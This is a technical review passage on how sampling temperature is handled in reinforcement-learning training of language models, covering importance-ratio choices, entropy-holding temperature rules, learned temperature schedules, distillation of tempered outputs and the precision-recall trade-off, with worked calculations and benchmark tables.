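At T = 1, training samples come from the policy itself. At any other T, they come from a tempered policy π_T, whose token probabilities are proportional to π^(1/T). PPO and GRPO multiply each advantage by the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so developers have to decide where to apply T in that ratio.

| Ratio | Effect |
|---|---|
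| New π_T over old π_T | Trains the tempered policy |
| New π over old π_T | Trains the untempered policy, but only approximately if each token has its own ratio |
| New π over old π | Follows the gradient of neither policy |

The last version is an easy mistake to miss, because the ratio is 1 at the first update and nothing in the logs looks wrong. A short calculation, not taken from the papers discussed here, shows the bias. At a given prefix, let A(a) be the average advantage after token a, and Ā the average over all tokens drawn there. The average gradient for the logit of a is then

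π_T(a)·(A(a) − Ā) + Ā·(π_T(a) − π(a)).

The first term is the correct gradient for the tempered policy, multiplied by T. The second is the bias. When T is above 1, it flattens the policy where responses usually succeed and sharpens it where they usually fail, regardless of how good the individual tokens are. Suppose two equally good tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, T is 1.2 and Ā is 1. The correct gradient is zero, but the bias lowers the common token's logit and raises the rare one's, with a gradient of magnitude 0.04 for each.

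Mixing the two policies in one ratio can cause clipping to remove useful gradients. If one of two tokens has a probability of 1%, sampling at T = 1.2 draws it 2.1% of the time, so its ratio starts at 0.47. This is below the usual lower limit of 0.8, where clipping removes the gradient for tokens with a negative advantage. The policy then can't learn from failures that involve the tokens the higher temperature was meant to try.

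In *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this choice. They sampled with a temperature that varied from token to token, then used either the same temperatures or one fixed value in the update. Using the same temperatures gave better results and steadier training, especially early on, when the gradients were large. They tested only models with 1.5 billion parameters, but the result agrees with the calculation.

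Even with consistent ratios, the sampling temperature T puts no lasting pressure on entropy. The network can multiply its logits by T, which cancels the division by T and restores the original distribution. Every policy available at T = 1 is therefore also available at T = 1.2, and the highest achievable reward is the same. Unlike an entropy bonus, T does not change which policy is optimal, only the samples the policy learns from during training.

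Sampling from a model at a different temperature from the one used in training also changes its behaviour. If a policy learns a 60–40 split at T = 1.2, sampling from it at T = 1 gives 62–38.

### Raising T to hold entropy steady

Liao, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, adjust T after each step to keep entropy at its initial level H₀:

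T ← T·(1 + T·log(H₀/H) / (log V + log log V)),

where H is the current average token entropy and V the vocabulary size. With 150,000 tokens and T = 1, the rule raises T by 0.7% if entropy is 10% below its initial level, and by 4.8% if entropy has halved.

The derivation assumes that one token is very likely and that the logits of all the others are lower by the same amount, so a small change in T has a large effect on entropy. If the entropy instead comes from two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, raising T by 4.8% increases entropy by only about 6%, and the rule would need many steps to restore entropy that had halved.

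Liao and colleagues prefer changing the sampling temperature to adding an entropy bonus, which keeps changing the policy even when all responses to a prompt get the same reward. They tested both on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distilled model, averaging three runs of each. The annealed version lowers the entropy target by 10% over the last two-fifths of training.

| Method | AIME 2024, 1 attempt | AIME 2024, 16 attempts | Four-test average, 1 attempt | Four-test average, 16 attempts |
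|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.7% | 59.8% | 51.2% | 79.8% |
| With entropy bonus | 23.2% | 56.7% | 49.7% | 78.4% |
| With temperature rule | 27.2% | 65.6% | 51.4% | 81.8% |
| With annealed rule | 26.1% | 62.0% | 51.9% | 80.7% |

The temperature rule helped most on AIME and when the model had many attempts. Its single-attempt gain across the four tests was only 0.3 points. The comparison tried only one coefficient for the entropy bonus, 0.0001, so it doesn't show that the temperature rule beats a well-tuned bonus.

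Liao and colleagues report a larger gain for a 7-billion-parameter model, from 37.5% to 42.8% on AIME 2024, using a combined method that also moves samples from easy prompts to hard ones. Without that reallocation, the model scored 39.8%, and its score over 16 attempts was the same as GRPO's.

The rule also holds steady the entropy of the samples, not the entropy of the model at T = 1. In the reported runs, T rose during training while the measured entropy stayed level. If that entropy was measured at the raised temperature, as the derivation implies, the model's entropy at T = 1 was still falling.

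### Mixing temperatures

Zhuang and colleagues say that developers often choose a training temperature by rule of thumb or a small sweep, and point out that the best temperature early in a run may cause a collapse later. One published recipe, Polaris, raises T gradually. In tests by Zhuang and colleagues, raising T by 0.1 every 50 steps worked about as well as a steady linear rise, but raising it by 0.05 every 25 steps lowered accuracy. They attribute the drop to the policy having too little time to settle between increases.

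They also sampled each prompt at several temperatures at once, to avoid relying on a single choice. With a single temperature, their 1.5-billion-parameter base model trained well only below about 1.4. A mixture of five temperatures from 1.0 to 1.4 did as well as the fastest single temperature at first and surpassed it at step 95. Mixing 1.0 with four temperatures from 1.8 to 2.1 still matched the best single setting. When the four higher temperatures ranged from 2.8 to 3.1, the score fell only from 0.56 to 0.51. A few samples at an ordinary temperature seem to be enough for the model to keep learning.

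Another of their methods uses a high temperature only where the next-token distribution is uncertain. Compared with DAPO at T = 1, it raised average accuracy on AIME 2024 from 18.0% to 23.5%, but it lowered the chance of solving an AIME 2025 problem within 256 attempts from 51.7% to 40.5%, below the untrained model's 44.4%. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra exploration, which they say spreads probability over more solution paths. A wider spread would normally help when the model has 256 attempts, so a loss of rarer solutions seems the more likely cause.

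The same method failed in a second setting, with a distilled DeepSeek model and longer responses. Test accuracy was competitive until step 100 and then dropped sharply, while the training reward continued to match that of the T = 1 run.

### Learning T in an outer loop

Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR, treat the choice of T as a second learning problem. Their method, TAMPO, keeps a probability for each of ten temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5 and repeats these steps:

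1. Draw a temperature, sample responses at it and make a GRPO update with T in both parts of the ratio.
2. Calculate how likely each response would have been at all ten temperatures, and turn these likelihoods into weights that sum to one.
3. Multiply the weights by the response's advantage, so that a good response adds to the score of the temperatures that favour it and a bad one subtracts from it.
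4. Update a moving average of the scores and give higher-scoring temperatures more probability.

This needs no extra samples, because the code can calculate the likelihoods from the existing ones:

log π_T(y) = (1/T)·log π(y) − Σ_t log Σ_a π(a | s_t)^(1/T)

The expression is concave in 1/T, so it has at most one peak. A typical response is most likely at one particular temperature, but a response made entirely of the most probable tokens keeps getting more likely as T falls.

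TAMPO can credit a temperature only for responses that the policy has already produced. It therefore favours temperatures that would reproduce known successes, and does not measure how well a temperature finds new ones. In the main experiment, the average T was about 1.3 after a warm-up period and then gradually fell. Liao and colleagues' rule raised T instead, because it is designed to hold entropy constant as the policy becomes more certain.

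On five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 44.5% with TAMPO, compared with 42.6% at the best fixed temperature, 1.5, and 42.8% with a linear rise from 0.9 to 1.5. The comparison included fixed temperatures of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, but not the usual 1.0. The outer loop's own settings matter as much as T does. Always taking the highest-scoring temperature, instead of drawing from the better ones, lowered the average to 40.9%, below all three fixed temperatures.

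*Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) trains a small policy to choose the temperature before each token is sampled, based on the language model's internal state. The same reward trains this policy and the language model. The update treats the chosen temperatures as fixed and includes them when computing token probabilities, which avoids the mismatched ratio.

### Distilling a high temperature into the weights

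*Internalize the Temperature* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for restoring entropy after it has collapsed. The method pauses reinforcement learning, trains the model to imitate its own output distribution at T = 1.2, and then resumes reinforcement learning. The teacher is the same network with its logits divided by 1.2, so no second model is needed.

At each position, let q be the current distribution and p_T the tempered copy, treated as fixed for that step. The forward version minimises KL(p_T‖q) and the reverse version minimises KL(q‖p_T). The paper shows that the reverse version's gradient is exactly

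∇KL(q‖p_T) = −(1 − 1/T)·∇H(q).

Minimising it is the same as maximising token entropy, and T affects only the speed. Reverse distillation is therefore the same as training for a few steps on an ordinary entropy bonus with no reward.

The forward version moves each token's probability towards the tempered copy, but that copy is recalculated from the current model at every step, so the target keeps moving and entropy can keep rising until the distribution is uniform. In a long run on a collapsed 8-billion-parameter model, entropy stayed below 0.15 nats for 16 steps and then climbed to about 2.5 by step 31. On a base model that had not collapsed, it rose from 0.8 to more than 7 nats in 17 steps. Yang and colleagues therefore start the process only when entropy is very low, below 0.08 nats in their runs, and stop it soon after entropy passes 0.12. A frozen copy of the collapsed model would be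 a safer teacher because its tempered distribution would stay fixed.

They compared the method with several alternatives, all based on DAPO. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 4B, 1 attempt | 4B, 8 attempts | 8B, 1 attempt | 8B, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 29.4% | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.6% |
| Entropy bonus of 0.001 | 29.9% | 44.0% | 35.4% | 49.8% |
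| Sampling at T = 1.2 after collapse | 30.9% | 44.7% | 35.9% | 52.7% |
| Temperature schedule modelled on TAMPO | 29.7% | 44.1% | 34.7% | 49.9% |
| Reverse distillation | 31.0% | 45.4% | 36.0% | 50.1% |
| Forward distillation | 31.5% | 46.1% | 36.6% | 54.7% |

Forward distillation did best in every column, but raising T to a constant 1.2 came within 0.7 points on single attempts. Its two-point lead with eight attempts on the larger model comes almost entirely from solving three more problems across three 30-problem AIME tests. The learned schedule did worse than the constant increase on both models, which weakens the case for an outer loop.

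Yang and colleagues attribute the advantage over tempered sampling partly to a mismatch between the policy that generates the samples and the policy being trained. Consistent ratios remove that mismatch. Sampling from logits z/1.2 at T = 1 gives the same distribution over text as sampling from logits z at T = 1.2, so an exact distillation would start the next stage with the same sampling distribution. Any difference would then have to come from the size of the updates and from testing both models at T = 1, which sharpens only the one trained at 1.2.

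The method may be more useful for rescuing a run than for improving one. With only 2,048 training prompts, entropy under DAPO fell below 0.04 nats, and reward began to decline after about 200 steps. Training remained stable after the distillation. The procedure adds about 15–17% to training time.

### Matching entropy after training

If training has only made a model too certain, raising T afterwards should bring back the solutions it has stopped producing. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, where they compared trained models with their base models. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as attempts increased. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128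 attempts.

They raised the trained model's T until its output entropy matched that of the base model at T = 0.6. The trained model then solved slightly more problems over many attempts than it had at T = 0.6, but still fewer than the base model. They conclude that lower entropy contributes to the loss of coverage but can't fully explain it.

Two models can have equal entropy but unequal coverage. Suppose a base model chooses between two solution methods with equal probability, and training reduces one of them to 0.1%. Raising the temperature T to 1.2 increases that method's probability to only 0.3%. Raising it to 10% would take T = 3.1. At that temperature, every wrong token that had a 0.1% probability against a single right one would also rise to 10%. A moderate temperature can make the total entropy match the base model's by adding a little noise at many positions, while the suppressed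 method remains rare.

The test shows that changing a finished model's temperature doesn't undo the training, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the policy had kept more entropy throughout training. With 256 attempts, the model trained with AER solved more AIME problems than its base model, which suggests that intervening earlier can preserve more of the base model's ability.

### When a higher temperature reduces coverage

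*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) separates two qualities that entropy does not distinguish. Precision is the share of a model's output that is plausible under a reference distribution, such as human text. Recall is the share of the reference distribution that the model covers. A model that outputs random strings has high entropy but almost no recall.

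They prove that both quantities are limited by how few strings are acceptable. In a simplified form, if a fraction s of the vocabulary is acceptable at each of L positions, and Z is the largest gap between any two logits, precision is at most

(s·exp(Z/T))^L.

At high T the exponential shrinks towards 1, and the bound falls towards s^L, the precision of random typing. But the bound is not very informative at ordinary temperatures. With s = 0.03%, roughly their estimate for programming problems, and a logit gap of 20, it drops below 1 only when T exceeds about 2.5.

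A constructed example shows how moderate temperatures can affect recall. Suppose the model gives some acceptable tokens too little probability at one position and gives unacceptable tokens a little probability at another. Raising T makes both kinds of token more likely. Recall can therefore rise at first, but it falls once the harm at the second position outweighs the benefit at the first. The fall starts at a lower T when few tokens are acceptable.

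Models trained to write multiplication problems followed this pattern, with recall rising and then dropping to zero. On CodeContests, a set of 165 hard programming problems, and on story writing, recall hardly improved before it fell. The programming result should be interpreted with some care because Verine and colleagues measure recall as the success rate over 100 attempts minus the rate over one. If single-attempt success rises from 10% to 20% while the model still solves 40% of problems within 100 attempts, this measure falls from 30 to 20 points.

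They propose training for coverage first, then lowering T if the output is too noisy. One of their losses, for supervised training on example texts, multiplies the usual loss for each token by π^(−0.4), where π is the model's probability for that token, treated as a constant. This gives a token with a probability of 1% about six times the weight of one with a probability near 100%. On simple Python problems, a one-billion-parameter model trained in the ordinary way reached its best recall, 0.47, at T = 1.6, with a precision of 0.20. With the new loss, it reached a recall of 0.50 at T = 1, with a precision of 0.21.

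The gain is small, and the new losses were sometimes less stable in training. On story writing, a second loss raised the same model's recall from 8.9 to 12.6 with almost no change in precision. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it raised recall from 4.4 to 26.9 but lowered precision from 83.3 to 57.1.
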